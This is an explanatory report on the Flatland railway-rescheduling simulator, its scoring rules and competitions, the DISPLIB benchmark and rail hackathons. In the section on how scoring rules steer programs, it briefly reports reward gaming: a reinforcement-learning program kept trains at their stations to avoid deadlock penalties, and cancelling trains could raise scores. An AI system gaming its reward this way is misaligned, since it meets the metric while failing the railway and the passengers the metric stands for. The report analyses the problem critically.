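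An interlocking would also have prevented this deadlock, because B sets off first and its route would keep A's exit signal at stop. Real deadlocks usually need more trains. If two eastbound trains fill both tracks of the loop and a westbound train is waiting outside it on the single track, no train can go forward even if all the signals are working correctly. On a real railway, staff can then order a train to back up, though this is slow, but in Flatland the deadlock is permanent.

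### What the program can observe

A program receives a list of numbers, called an observation, in place of the track diagram a dispatcher looks at. Flatland offers three kinds, and researchers can also design their own.

The global observation lists, for every cell in the grid, the train's own position and direction, the positions of other trains, breakdowns, speeds and the number of trains waiting to depart there. It leaves out very little, but it becomes large. The map for a 2026 competition has 18,000 cells. With five numbers per cell and 532 trains, the program would receive almost 48 million numbers per step, most of them about empty ground.

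The local grid observation shows only a window around the train. It is much smaller, but it covers the fields beside the track as fully as the track ahead. In experiments by Mohanty and colleagues, programs that learned from it did worse than a simple rule that sent every train along its shortest path.

The tree observation traces each possible path along the rails from the train's position to the next switch, where it branches again. Each branch records, among other things, the distance to the train's target, possible conflicts and any trains coming the other way. When A is in cell 4, for example, its tree can include B, which faces it on the only track beyond the loop. But the tree ends after a set number of switches. On a longer line, B might be beyond the last branch, and the program could send A out of the loop without any sign of B in its data.

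All these observations are correct and up to date within their range. An unmodified Flatland cannot reproduce a case like the freight driver's unrecorded phone call, because everything that affects the trains is already in the simulator's data.

### From delays to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for the program's performance. In 2020, each train lost a point for every step until it reached its target, and all trains received a bonus when the last one arrived. This rewarded fast journeys, but a train on a long route lost points even if it was punctual.

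Flatland 3 added the timetable to the reward. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, a train loses no points if it arrives on time and one point for each step it is late. A train still travelling when the episode ends loses points for the delay it would have if it could take the shortest path from its current position to its destination.

Suppose the simulation of A and B ends after 20 steps and both trains should arrive by step 8. If A waits, each train loses 3 points, so the total is −6. If A goes on, it is still three cells from its target at step 20. It could arrive at step 23 at the earliest, so it loses 15 points. B is six cells away and loses 18, for a total of −33.

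Longer simulations with more trains produce larger totals, so competition organisers put them on a common scale. In the Flatland 3 competition, AIcrowd's *Evaluation Metrics* divided the total by the number of steps times the number of trains. On that scale, waiting scores −0.15 and deadlock about −0.83. Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, for the 2026 competition, adds 1 to the result so that a perfect run scores 1. It also deducts at least 100 points for each train that fails to arrive, but caps each train's loss at the number of steps. Under these rules, waiting scores 0.85 and deadlock scores 0.

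The reward weights set priorities that a railway would normally set for itself. Under the default settings in Flatland Association's *flatland.envs.rewards module*, a train that never departs loses only its normal travel time, which is 8 points for A, so a program could improve its score by cancelling A whenever it expected A to be more than eight steps late. The 2026 competition multiplies this penalty by five, which raises the threshold to 40 steps if the simulation is long enough for the cap not to matter. It also treats one missed stop as equal to 50 steps of delay at the target. The weights are the same for every train, so delaying a full express is no worse than delaying an empty freight train by the same amount. Researchers can use their own reward instead, but they then have to explain whose priorities it represents.

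### What the model leaves out

Flatland's omissions matter more for some questions than for others.

| Omission | Questions it affects |
|---|---|
| Signals, interlocking and release times | How many trains can a line carry? Could the plan lead staff into an unsafe action? |
| Gradual braking, which is off by default | Does slowing a train early save time or energy? |
| Crews and vehicle rosters | Could the railway carry out the plan? |
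| Passengers and their connections | Is the plan better for the people on the trains? |
| Telephone calls | Does the dispatcher have time to act? How heavy is the workload? |
| Missing or wrong data | Can the dispatcher recognise bad advice? |

Researchers can still compare two algorithms despite most of these gaps, because both face the same simplified railway. If one leaves trains blocking each other much more often, that is useful to know even though the simulation leaves out crews and telephone calls. The exact delays are less reliable, as A's extra step in the loop showed.

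The last two rows of the table are the most serious for a study of dispatchers working with AI. A dispatcher who has the same complete data as the program has little to add except judgement about priorities. Experimenters would have to withhold some of the data from the program and give it to the dispatcher another way, such as through a scripted phone call. They could also withhold from both how much longer a breakdown will last.

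Flatland cannot measure the risk of a collision, because it does not allow two trains into the same cell. If someone rebuilt the single track at Bad Aibling in Flatland and sent the two trains towards each other, the trains would stop facing each other and the simulator would record a deadlock. Flatland also has no substitute signal. A study of that accident would need a model of the interlocking, the ways to bypass it and the people who use them.

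The 2026 scoring rules include a penalty called "collision", with a factor of 250. Flatland can apply such a penalty when it has to force a train to stop because another is in the way, and the penalty increases with the train's speed. This usefully discourages plans that rely on the protection system to stop trains, but a low number of these penalties is not evidence that a railway is safe.

### Why researchers accept the simplification

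Reinforcement learning needs a fast simulator because it learns from a very large number of attempts. Mohanty and colleagues trained each of their standard programs for 15 million steps on small networks with five trains. Simulating that many steps would take about four hours at a thousandth of a second per step, but more than 17 days at a tenth of a second. Researchers also usually need several runs to see whether a result was luck.

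Outsiders can also download Flatland, read its code and change it. This was part of the task in the 2020 competition, where participants could design their own observations from the simulator's full internal data. Others can repeat a run with the same breakdowns by using the same random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance events.

Planners use more detailed simulators to answer different questions. Open Source Railway Designer, a free tool begun at SNCF's infrastructure company, calculates running times from the train's power and weight, the gradients and the signalling. Planners can use it to check whether a heavier train can keep to its timetable or whether another train will fit on the line. OpenTrack and RailSys, two commercial programs, help them study how track layouts affect capacity and timetable stability. All three need much more data about the railway than Flatland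 does.

Greater detail can also make a trained program harder to use elsewhere. S. Schneider, A. Ramesh and colleagues used a detailed proprietary simulator in work from 2024, and *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* lists dependence on that simulator and a fixed track layout as the work's limitations. Flatland's random networks make it easier to check whether a program has learned something general, but they don't show whether it would work on a real line. A promising program therefore still needs testing in a more detailed model.

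### More realistic scenarios and human operators

Recent versions of Flatland have added some features of real railways that earlier ones lacked. Since version 4.0.6, trains can accelerate and brake gradually. For example, if each stop command reduces the speed by a quarter of the maximum, a train at full speed needs four steps to halt. The 2026 competition did not use this option. According to Flatland Association's *ECML 2026*, its trains either ran at the top speed for their category or stood still.

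The competition used a fixed map with 28 stations, and its trains stopped along the way. Flatland Association's *Level Configurations* describes 35 scenarios with between 8 and 532 trains. The easiest have no disruptions. Later ones add breakdowns and late departures, and the hardest also include infrastructure failures. The organisers set the lines and initial timetables by hand and hid most of them from participants. Every submission faced the same sequence of disruptions.

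The same control over events is useful in experiments with people. Flatland now has an "effects generator", a component that can change the simulation at the start or end of a step. An experimenter could use it to make train B break down at the same moment for every dispatcher and then compare how they respond.

The AI4REALNET project has also extended its simulators so that people can take part in a running simulation. CORDIS lists standard connections between the simulators and other software, programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and a common screen for power grids, railways and air traffic control. AI4REALNET publishes the code for this shared platform, InteractiveAI, and its own copy of Flatland. The project's test plan has 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures across the three industries, with procedures for assessing workload and trust.

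For a dispatcher to work in Flatland, the simulator needs more than a screen. Nobody can choose an action for each of several hundred trains at every step, so the software also has to translate an instruction such as "hold A in the loop until B has passed" into individual actions.

The experimenters also must decide how fast the simulation runs. Flatland advances only when another program requests the next step, so it can wait indefinitely for an answer. In the loop example, A must receive the order to wait within four steps of B's breakdown. At one step every ten seconds, the dispatcher has 40 seconds to notice the breakdown, consider any advice and respond. Pausing the simulation until the dispatcher answers removes this time pressure.

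## What have shared challenges shown about automatic rescheduling?

In the first three Flatland competitions, held between 2019 and 2021, planning programs from operations research (OR) beat programs trained by reinforcement learning (RL). RL programs published since then have come much closer. In DISPLIB, a competition that used data from real railways, even the strongest entries could not find the optimal solution to every problem within ten minutes. The programs worked alone in all of these competitions, so the results show how good the plans a dispatcher might one day receive are, but not what the dispatcher would do with them.

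### 2019: a planner wins a contest aimed at learning

SBB ran the first competition from July 2019 to January 2020 and offered prizes worth 30,000 Swiss francs, according to AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary*. Laurent, Schneider and colleagues (2021) write in *Flatland Competition 2020* that the organisers wanted new approaches, with a special emphasis on RL. The winner, a software engineer named Mugurel-Ionut Andreica, did not use RL. In an interview for AIcrowd's *Winner's Perspective*, Andreica described such contests as a hobby for the evenings after work.

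The 2019-2020 Flatland challenge scored entries by the share of trains that reached their destinations in time. Andreica (2021), in *Winning Solution of the AIcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020*, reports that the winning entry averaged 99 per cent over 250 tests. The runner-up reached 96 per cent.

Andreica's program searches for paths through time as well as space. A cell that another train occupies at step 40 may be free at step 41, so the program treats waiting a step as a possible move. It plans one train at a time, and each new path must avoid the existing ones. It plans fast trains first, because a train that has arrived can no longer break down in front of the others. Among trains of equal speed, it tries many random orders and keeps the best result.

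The main difficulty was handling breakdowns. When a train stops unexpectedly, the program first tries to keep the order in which trains were due to enter each cell, and delays the trains behind it to do so. This would rule out deadlocks if every train could stop at any moment, but in the 2019 version of Flatland, a slow train that had started to move into a cell could not stop halfway. Two trains heading for the same cell could therefore arrive in the wrong order and block each other.

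An early version of Andreica's program ignored the risk of deadlock and got 96.5 per cent of trains to their destinations. Andreica then prevented any two trains from moving towards the same cell at overlapping times. This eliminated the deadlocks and raised the score to about 97.5 per cent, but it spaced the trains so far apart that there was little room for further gains. Relaxing the rule where a deadlock seemed unlikely allowed more trains to arrive. Late in the contest, Andreica also fixed an indexing error that had been in the code from the beginning, which raised the score from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent. Fixing that one error improved the score almost as much as eliminating the deadlocks had, so small differences between ranks may be a poor guide to the quality of the underlying methods.

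Andreica, who had not tried RL, guessed that it did badly because a single wrong move in Flatland can be impossible to undo, and a program that does not plan ahead easily makes such moves.

### 2020: two tracks and an eight-hour limit

The second competition was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AIcrowd counted more than 700 participants from 51 countries and over 2,000 submissions. It had one track for RL and another for all other methods, and participants labelled their own programs.

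The rules differed from those of 2019. All trains now moved at one cell per step, and they had no timetable to keep. Leaving aside the small bonus for bringing every train home, the score for one network was:

score = 1 − (average number of steps until a train arrives ÷ step limit)

If the limit is 400 steps and trains arrive after 100 on average, the score is 0.75. A train that never arrives counts as taking all 400 steps. Each program started with small networks and moved on to larger ones, and the organisers added up its scores for all the networks it got through. A program had ten minutes for its first plan on each network, ten seconds for each step after that, and eight hours in total. The evaluation ended early if fewer than a quarter of the trains arrived in a test of ten networks, or if the program ran out of time on ten networks in a row.

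Laurent and colleagues compare the winner with three of the RL entries. The last column divides each team's total by its number of networks.

| Team | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Networks | Score per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | OR | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 | 0.82 |
| JBR_HSE | RL | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 | 0.64 |
| Netcetera | RL | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 | 0.79 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | RL | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 | 0.56 |

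JBR_HSE won the RL track, although Netcetera got a larger share of its trains to their destinations and scored more per network. Netcetera's program used up its eight hours after 229 networks, while JBR_HSE's faster program collected points from about a hundred more. Those later networks were also larger and harder, which lowered JBR_HSE's averages. The ranking therefore combines plan quality with computing speed and does not show which program would handle the same traffic better.

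The gap between OR and RL is harder to explain away. The winner attempted the most networks, including the hardest, and still had the highest score per network. The runner-up outside the RL track, MasterFlatland, scored 296.3, so the gap did not depend on one exceptional team.

### How the 2020 winner planned

An_Old_Driver was a team of four doctoral students who worked on multi-agent path finding, the problem of moving many vehicles or robots at once without collisions. A typical application is coordinating warehouse robots. In *Making the (Virtual) Trains Run On Time*, Gaima (2021) quotes one of the students as saying that nobody on the team had worked on transport networks before.

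The program starts with prioritised planning, which is similar to Andreica's method. It puts the trains in order and gives each one the quickest path that avoids the paths already planned. To save time, it treats each unbroken period in which a cell is free as a single option. If a cell is free from step 10 to step 50, the program considers one interval instead of 41 separate steps.

The result depends heavily on the order in which the program plans the trains. Suppose train A needs a single-track section for 20 steps and train B needs it for 2, and both reach it at the same time. B waits 20 steps if the program plans A first, but A waits only 2 if it plans B first. With hundreds of trains, there are too many possible orders to try them all.

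The team therefore added large neighbourhood search. The program removes the paths of a small group of trains, leaves the others as they are, and plans the group again. It keeps the new paths if the total travel time falls and otherwise restores the old ones. It then picks another group. In the example, a round that removes both A and B gives B a chance to go first. The program ran four searches in parallel, one on each processor core.

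After a breakdown, the program can keep the trains in their planned order at every location, as Andreica's did. This avoids deadlocks but makes some trains wait unnecessarily. So the program lists the switches and crossings that the broken-down train has yet to pass, finds the trains due to use any of them after it, and plans new paths for those trains until it runs out of time.

The last addition was lazy planning, in which the program plans only some of the trains at the start and the rest during the simulation. Some trains therefore depart later, but the network is less likely to fill up, and the later plans can account for breakdowns that have already happened.

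The team reported the score after each change:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Prioritised planning, keeping the order after breakdowns | 282.6 |
| With free intervals in place of single steps | 285.4 |
| With large neighbourhood search | 289.1 |
| With replanning after breakdowns | 291.9 |
| With lazy planning | 297.5 |

The simplest version was already far ahead of the best RL entry. Holding trains back produced the largest single improvement, as well as many of the RL teams' gains.

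### How the best RL entry worked

In JBR_HSE's program, every train uses a copy of the same neural network and makes a decision at each switch. The network receives the train's state, a tree of the track ahead up to three branches deep, and messages from trains in that tree. These messages are lists of numbers, and the network learns during training what to put in them and how to use them. At the start of each run, every train gets a random number that can act as its priority.

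During training, a train gained 10 points for arriving and lost 5 for getting into a deadlock. It also gained 0.01 points for each cell it moved closer to its destination. Without these small rewards, a train would rarely learn anything from its early attempts, because it would hardly ever arrive.

The team then trained a second program to estimate each train's chance of arriving. A train could start only if its estimate was above a threshold, which began at 92 per cent and fell over time. According to the team, the messages between trains helped more than any other change to the standard learning method.

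The other RL teams added rules of their own. Netcetera gave priority to the train with the most conflicts, so that its departure would clear the way for as many others as possible. MARMot-Lab-NUS allowed only one train at a time into a cluster of switches. All of the successful RL teams limited the number of trains on the grid. The contest was therefore not a clean comparison of RL and OR, because the RL entries relied partly on hand-written rules like those in OR programs.

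Laurent and colleagues attribute the OR methods' lead over RL to central search. A planner that searches over all the trains' moves together can find manoeuvres that require several trains to cooperate. With RL, each train chose its own moves from limited information, and one deadlock could cause a chain of others.

### 2021: timetables and a wider gap

In Flatland 3, the 2021 competition, trains had timetables and different speeds. It had 15 stages of ten networks each, from 7 trains on a small grid to 425 on a large one, so a perfect score was 150. An_Old_Driver won again with 141.0 points. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* that the best reinforcement learning entry scored 27.9.

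The stopping rule makes this gap look larger than it was. A program advanced to the next stage only if at least a quarter of its trains arrived. No RL entry got past the fourth stage, which had 50 trains, so none could score more than 40 points. The RL programs clearly failed in dense traffic, but their plans were not necessarily five times worse on the networks they attempted.

After the competition, Jiang and colleagues built an RL program that scored 125.3 points, between the second- and third-placed OR entries. Earlier programs had flattened the tree of possible paths into one long list of numbers, which lost track of which branch led where. The new program used a neural network that processes the tree branch by branch. The team also rewrote the slow tree-building code to run 20 times faster, so the trees could extend more than ten levels ahead, compared with typically three in earlier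 programs.

In the first phase of training, 21 per cent of the trains never left their stations, because staying put was the surest way to avoid the penalty for deadlocks. The team then added a reward for departing, and the share of trains that arrived in 50-train networks rose from 70 to 86 per cent.

The comparison with the leaderboard is not exact, since the team ran its own tests with settings that largely followed the competition's. The program needed separately trained versions for networks of different sizes. It was also slow, averaging about 39 minutes in the largest stage, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the OR programs were faster. Still, the result shows that much of the RL deficit in 2021 came from the particular entries rather than a fixed limit of the approach.

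### Separate decisions for departing and driving

Maze-Flatland, an RL program from May 2026, builds on the observation that holding trains back matters a lot. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* explains that a normal RL program learns mostly about driving, because a train departs once but moves many times. In Flatland, the same "forward" action starts a waiting train and keeps a moving one going. Fewer than 15 per cent of forward actions in the program's test runs were departures.

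Maze-Flatland therefore trains two policies. One decides whether a train may depart, based on how full the network is and where the train's likely paths would conflict with those of other trains. Once the train is on the track, the other policy chooses at each switch whether to follow the planned path, take another or stop. A search procedure first tries many possible continuations, and both policies then learn to imitate the moves of trains that reached their destinations.

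The developers tested the program with 7 to 80 trains and 50 random seeds. With 80 trains, an average of about 40 arrived and at most four (5 per cent) ended in a deadlock. The other 36 or so never departed or were still on their way when the simulation ended. The program kept traffic moving mainly by keeping some trains off the network.

The program needed both its departure policy and its driving policy to do well in dense traffic. When the developers replaced the departure policy with a simple rule, the program did as well as before with up to 10 trains, but in heavier traffic it deadlocked about as often as a program with no strategy. When they kept the departure policy and replaced the driving policy, the program avoided some deadlocks by cancelling trains, but fewer trains arrived.

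With 7 or 10 trains, the 2020 winner's planner got the most trains to their destinations. In denser traffic, Maze-Flatland outperformed both that planner and Jiang and colleagues' program, but the test conditions had changed since the older programs were first tested. All trains now ran at full speed, which makes traffic denser than mixed speeds do, and the older programs did markedly worse than before. Scores from 2021 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

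*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* attributes the drop to the older programs' being designed for mixed speeds. This is plausible for Jiang and colleagues' program but less convincing for the 2020 winner, because trains in the 2020 competition also all ran at one speed, although without timetables. The planner's deadlocks are also odd, since the original program had a procedure for avoiding them after breakdowns. The version in this comparison may have lacked that procedure, or the procedure may not have suited the newer rules. Either way, the test does not establish that RL has overtaken the best OR planning.

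Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026), in *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, combine the two traditions more directly. Their trains learn by imitating solvers that see the whole network, and then act on local information. On difficult Flatland problems, their program did up to 23 per cent better than the RL method it builds on. Such comparisons will be easier to interpret if researchers use the same tests. The Flatland Association's *Flatland Benchmarks* offers a permanent set of tests with the 2021 settings and new random seeds.

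### DISPLIB: problems from real railways

These Flatland competitions used artificial networks. DISPLIB, a library of dispatching problems, has 112 problems that come from railway data. Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues (*DISPLIB*, 2025) started it because researchers usually tested their algorithms on one railway's private data, so nobody could compare the algorithms. Siemens Mobility in Italy and the American company Wabtec contributed data from dispatching systems. Other problems come from Norwegian lines and an earlier SBB competition. The smallest problem has 4 trains and the largest has 505.

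The format describes each train's journey as a set of operations, such as passing through a section or standing at a platform. Each operation has:

- a minimum duration,
- an earliest and a latest starting time,
- the track sections that the train needs for itself,
- a release time before another train may use each of those sections.

Links between the operations show which operations can follow each other. If a train can use either of two tracks in a station, the links divide and meet again after the station. The program has to choose one route for each train and a starting time for every operation on that route, so that no two trains use the same section at once.

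DISPLIB requires one overall order of operations, which rules out an error that checking times alone would miss. Suppose trains A and B face each other in neighbouring sections, and each needs the other's section from time 10. With release times of zero, both could move at exactly 10 without their scheduled times in either section overlapping, but on the track they would have to pass through each other. Under the ordering rule, A must leave its section before B can enter it, and B must leave its section before A can enter, so no valid order exists.

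Unlike Flatland, DISPLIB presents each disruption as a fixed snapshot. The program receives the delays at the start and computes one plan, and no train breaks down while the plan is being carried out. This suits OR methods and makes the plans easy to check, but it does not test how a program responds when its plan fails.

### First prize for the second-highest score

The DISPLIB competition ran from October 2024 to the end of April 2025. Teams could use at most ten minutes of computation on each problem. Kloster and colleagues say live operation usually requires a solution within one or two minutes, but they allowed more time so that teams could submit promising ideas without first making them fast. DISPLIB teams submitted their solutions, whereas Flatland's organisers run the submitted programs themselves.

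Fifteen teams took part, and 11 of them submitted a final report on their method. According to DISPLIB, the top three were close in total points but had very different strengths:

| Team | Total points | Points in "line 4 large" | Points in the two "line 8" groups | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openbus | 909 | 224 | 15 | Second |
| CSLS | 880 | 192 | 110 | First |
| v777v | 878 | 0 | 150 | Third |

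The judges considered the solutions from CSLS, Openbus and v777v comparable in quality, so they also weighed how new the ideas were and how well the reports explained them. CSLS won first prize for a purpose-built tree search that did very well on every type of problem. Openbus combined two methods, and v777v added new ideas to an established form of mathematical optimisation. The fourth team had 630 points.

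The judges' choice makes sense for a control room because a dispatcher needs a usable answer in every kind of disruption. A program that is excellent on one line but finds no plan on another would be hard to rely on. The points depend only on the order of the teams on each problem, so a plan that is one second better than the next earns the same advantage as one that is an hour better.

No team solved every problem optimally or came first in every category, and only a few found a valid plan for every problem. Kloster and colleagues say that finding a near-optimal plan for every problem in under a minute each would be a significant milestone. An assistant for dispatchers would need roughly that speed, because someone also needs time to read the plan.

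### The 2026 Flatland competition

The newest Flatland competition ran from 4 May to 29 June 2026 as part of ECML-PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. It had separate tracks for operations research and reinforcement learning, according to ECML-PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*. On 21 May, Adrian Egli of SBB advertised a "Real-World Baselines Challenge" on a mailing list for users of OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software. This appears to be the same competition, judging by the dates and wording. Egli described it as part of AI4REALNET and hoped it would influence future traffic management systems.

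A program had up to 30 minutes for each of the 35 scenarios but only five hours for all of them, an average of less than nine minutes each. The organisers provided four processor cores and no graphics processors, the chips that usually run large neural networks. As in earlier years, the evaluation stopped when fewer than a quarter of the trains at one level of difficulty completed their journeys.

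The Flatland Association says it designed the scenarios and scoring to encourage RL. The switch to a fixed map probably helps. Earlier competitions tested programs on unfamiliar networks, while an RL program can now practise on the same tracks and stations that appear in the test. A real railway also has a fixed network, so this is a reasonable test. But a good result would not show that the program could work in another region without new training.

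The competition page lists 6 July as the planned date for announcing the winners but gives no ranking. The map, the disruptions and the scoring have all changed since the 2019 to 2021 competitions, so even a clear RL victory would not simply reverse those earlier results.

The division into OR and RL may also become less useful. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests software by itself, could produce a conventional planner and enter it in the OR track. The ranking would then partly measure the agent's programming skill, which would not be clear from the track's name. A fair test of coding agents would have to record how much human help they had and how many attempts they made.

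### How scoring rules steer the programs

The trains that did not depart in Jiang and colleagues' first training phase were correctly following a scoring rule that was wrong. Following the official scores can also lead to plans that a railway would not want.

The 2021 rules penalised trains that never arrived only lightly. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, and a train due by step 800 gets stuck 80 steps from its destination. It loses 200 of a possible 1,000 points for lateness and 80 for the remaining distance, so it scores 0.72, compared with 1 for a punctual train. This explains how Jiang and colleagues' program could score 0.72 in the largest stage although only 39 per cent of the trains arrived. Over the whole test, the program outscored the third-placed OR team, 125.3 to 118.0, but 66 per cent of its trains arrived, compared with 77 per cent of that team's.

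DISPLIB lets the person who writes a problem choose how to count delay. Each train can have several cost terms of this form:

cost = rate × max(0, time − threshold) + fixed charge once the threshold is reached

Kloster and colleagues give two examples, each with thresholds at 0, 180 and 360 seconds of delay. In the first, the penalty per second increases at each threshold. In the second, a train gains one penalty point at each threshold and none in between. Suppose a dispatcher can either make one train 400 seconds late and keep another slightly early, or make both trains 200 seconds late.

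| Plan | Rising cost per second | One point per threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One train 400 seconds late | 400 + 220 + 40 = 660 | 3 |
| Both trains 200 seconds late | 2 × (200 + 20) = 440 | 4 |

The first rule favours spreading the delay across trains, and the second favours concentrating it on one. Passengers with tight connections might prefer the first, while a railway that publishes the share of its trains less than three minutes late has a reason to prefer the second. An algorithm can only find the best plan for the rule it is given, so two railways with the same trains and tracks could disagree about which program won.

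### What the rankings hide

Under the 2020 rules, a train that never left its station scored the same as one that stood on the main line until the end. But passengers of a cancelled train can take the next one, while passengers on a blocked train are stuck in it and the trains behind cannot pass. Maze-Flatland addresses this by reporting arrivals, deadlocks, delays and cancellations separately. DISPLIB problems can include cancellation as an extra route that leads straight to the end of the journey and carries a high fixed penalty. Someone then has to decide how many minutes of delay a cancellation should count as, and that decision may affect the plan more than the choice of algorithm.

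Fairness between train operators does not appear in the scores either. Andreica's rule of planning fast trains first is a good way to get many trains to their destinations, but if one company runs the expresses and another runs the freight trains, the freight company's trains always have to fit around the expresses. DB InfraGO, for example, would have to justify such a pattern. A score that adds up a separate penalty for each train cannot express a limit such as "no company may bear more than 60 per cent of the delay". The organisers would have to add the limit as a rule or measure each company's share afterwards.

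The rankings also don't measure how much work a plan creates. Suppose plan A causes 60 minutes of total delay and changes the orders of 3 trains, while plan B causes 55 minutes and changes the orders of 25. Plan B would win a competition. But if the dispatcher has to make a two-minute call to a signaller about each change, plan A needs 6 minutes of calls and plan B needs 50, by which time most of plan B would be out of date. The winning program of 2020 could change its plans at any step without penalty, because Flatland carried out its instructions at once.

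### No dispatcher in the test

AIcrowd's *Flatland Challenge Official Rules*, from one of the earlier competitions, state that an algorithm scores the entries using random seeds unknown to participants. This makes the ranking fair and repeatable, but it also means that nobody has to read a proposal, question it or decide whether to accept it. DISPLIB's human judges assessed reports about algorithms and did not use the programs to run trains.

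A program that ranks higher can still make for a worse team. Suppose program A finds the right answer in 95 of 100 conflicts and program B in 90, while dispatchers working alone are right in 80. Program A's plans are long and hard to check, so dispatchers manage to use them in only 40 of the 100 conflicts and rely on their own judgement in the rest. Program B makes small changes that they can check quickly, and they use its plans in 90. If the difficult conflicts are spread evenly, the results are:

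- with program A: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 = 86 right decisions;
- with program B: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 right decisions.

The figures are invented, and real dispatchers would not choose at random which advice to follow. If they were good at spotting program A's mistakes, the team could do better than either the dispatchers or the program alone. If they followed its wrong advice and ignored its right advice, the team could do worse than dispatchers without help. A competition between programs does not measure how often either happens.

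## What can a railway hackathon test, and what can it not?

Unlike online competitions, hackathons put developers and railway staff in the same room. Within hours or days, they can reveal that a problem is badly defined, that important data are missing or that a planned tool would not fit into a dispatcher's working day. They cannot measure how an AI system affects safety, workload or reliance on its advice.

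### Recent events

ÖBB's *Hack4Rail 2026* (2026) describes Hack4Rail as an employee hackathon that the Austrian, Swiss and German railways (ÖBB, SBB and DB) have held since 2018. Staff from other member railways of the OpenRail Association, which promotes open-source railway software, can also take part.

SBB also invited several AI companies to look for ways to support the staff of its train control centre. One of them, ti&m, describes in *AI Challenge with SBB* how its developers worked on the task over three evenings it called AI Nights.

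The third event, AI on Track, was part of the InnoTrans trade fair in Berlin. Global Railway Review's *InnoTrans launches AI rail hackathon* listed disruption management among the planned topics. According to InnoTrans' *AI on Track 2026*, the sponsors eventually set challenges on Berlin's underground operations, train air conditioning and ticket booking, so at most one of the three involved dispatching.

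| Event | Date and place | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack4Rail 2025 | 23–25 June 2025, Bern | About 170 people in 21 teams | Prototypes, with four named winners |
| Hack4Rail 2026 | 22–24 June 2026, Vienna | 120 places | Prototypes for 18 challenges |
| AI Nights | Three evenings, Olten and Bern | About 20 developers, with control-centre experts | A working tool, a proof of concept and a concept |
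| AI on Track | 23–25 September 2026, Berlin | 60 to 80 expected | Prototypes for three challenges |

### A challenge on human-AI teaming

Of these events, Hack4Rail 2025 was the most relevant to human-AI teaming. One of its 11 announced challenges was to develop an explainable interface through which dispatchers and an AI system could manage rail traffic together (Hack4Rail, 2025). The goal was a working open-source prototype, built on Flatland, with realistic disruptions such as infrastructure faults and unplanned delays. The prototype was also meant to help evaluate how well the collaboration worked and which explanations it needed.

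Two days leave very little time to test an interface with users. In the programme in ÖBB's *Hack4Rail* (2025), teams formed on the first evening and then had about twelve and a half hours of scheduled work, including pitch training. The programme had no slot for testing prototypes with users. If 12 dispatchers each tried the interface for half an hour with explanations and half an hour without, the trials would take 12 hours on one workstation, leaving almost no scheduled time to build the interface.

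A team could still have built something useful, such as a screen on which a dispatcher can hold a train and see why the program would have sent it on. AI4REALNET's code repository *T3.4-with-HMI* has the kind of parts needed. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls the trains in Flatland, and a person can add high-level decisions through a graphical interface while the simulation runs. A team that started from code like this could spend its time on the explanations.

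No result from the challenge appears to be public. Teams formed on site, so it is unclear whether any team took it up. The four winners named in the OpenRail Association's *Annual Report 2025* dealt with passenger counts at stations, CO₂ emissions from travel and trip planning. A good dispatching prototype could have lost to these projects, but without a published account, researchers cannot learn which explanations a team tried or what data it lacked.

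Schneider (2026) went beyond a demonstration by trying a dispatching method for major disruptions in five Flatland scenarios. The method does not use machine learning, and the same input always produces the same decision. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for individual decisions and adjust the program's settings within fixed limits. Other researchers can repeat such runs and look for cases where the method does badly, which they cannot do with a pitch.

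### A decision aid for SBB's control centre

The AI Nights produced a dispatching prototype whose development is better documented. SBB set the broad task. On the first evening, control-centre staff in Olten explained their work and let the developers watch it. Together they identified the main difficulties and assessed possible solutions for benefit, feasibility and relevance. The developers then built and refined their prototypes over two evenings in Bern.

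One prototype recommends what to do with individual trains during a disruption. ti&m trained it on historical data and past decisions, and kept working on it after the three evenings. In mid-December the company presented its projects to SBB staff and the other participating companies. Its account mentions feedback from SBB but no jury, measurements or trial in the control centre.

The company claims that the program gives staff the benefit of experience in urgent decisions. But a program trained on past decisions learns what dispatchers did, which may not have been the best choice, and the records do not show how the alternative would have turned out. High agreement with past decisions may also mean little. If dispatchers held the freight train in 85 of 100 cases, a program that always recommends holding it agrees with them 85 per cent of the time, but it is wrong whenever the dispatcher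 had a good reason not to hold it, such as a phone call about a failing locomotive.

Another prototype from the same evenings might help with those phone calls. It uses speech recognition and a language model to transcribe conversations between control-centre staff and drivers and organise the content. If the decision aid could read these notes, it would have the driver's report of lost power. The company does not report connecting the two tools, and a connection would need careful testing. Suppose a useful note must have the right train number, place, fault and time, and the tool gets each right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all four are right in about 89 per cent of calls (0.97⁴), so roughly one call in nine would give the decision aid at least one wrong detail.

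The third project, for major incidents, would have based automatic recommendations on SBB's existing plans. It remained a concept, and ti&m decided not to invest more in it outside a dedicated project with SBB.

### What a short event can reveal

A hackathon is a good test of whether a problem is well defined. The Bern brief included the question of which explanations a successful interaction needs, but it did not define success. A team would have had to choose between less delay, faster decisions and fewer cases of accepting wrong advice. If two teams make different choices, the organisers know that the brief needs more work.

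Giving two teams the same brief can also help to identify the source of a difficulty. ÖBB's *Summary Pitches 3LH*, from an earlier Hack4Rail, lists two teams that worked on an app for booking train and bus journeys across Europe. When both teams on a brief ask for the same missing data, the gap probably comes from the problem rather than from one team's approach.

Missing data quickly become obvious at a hackathon because nobody has time to wait for them. According to the OpenRail Association, getting access to some databases at the French infrastructure company SNCF Réseau takes weeks. The organisers of a two-day event have to supply a prepared file or a simulator instead. This lets the team keep working, but someone still has to solve the access problem before the tool can run in a control room.

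It is also easy to check whether tools from different groups work together. For example, when a dispatcher clicks "hold" in one team's interface, participants can see whether the train stops in the other team's simulator.

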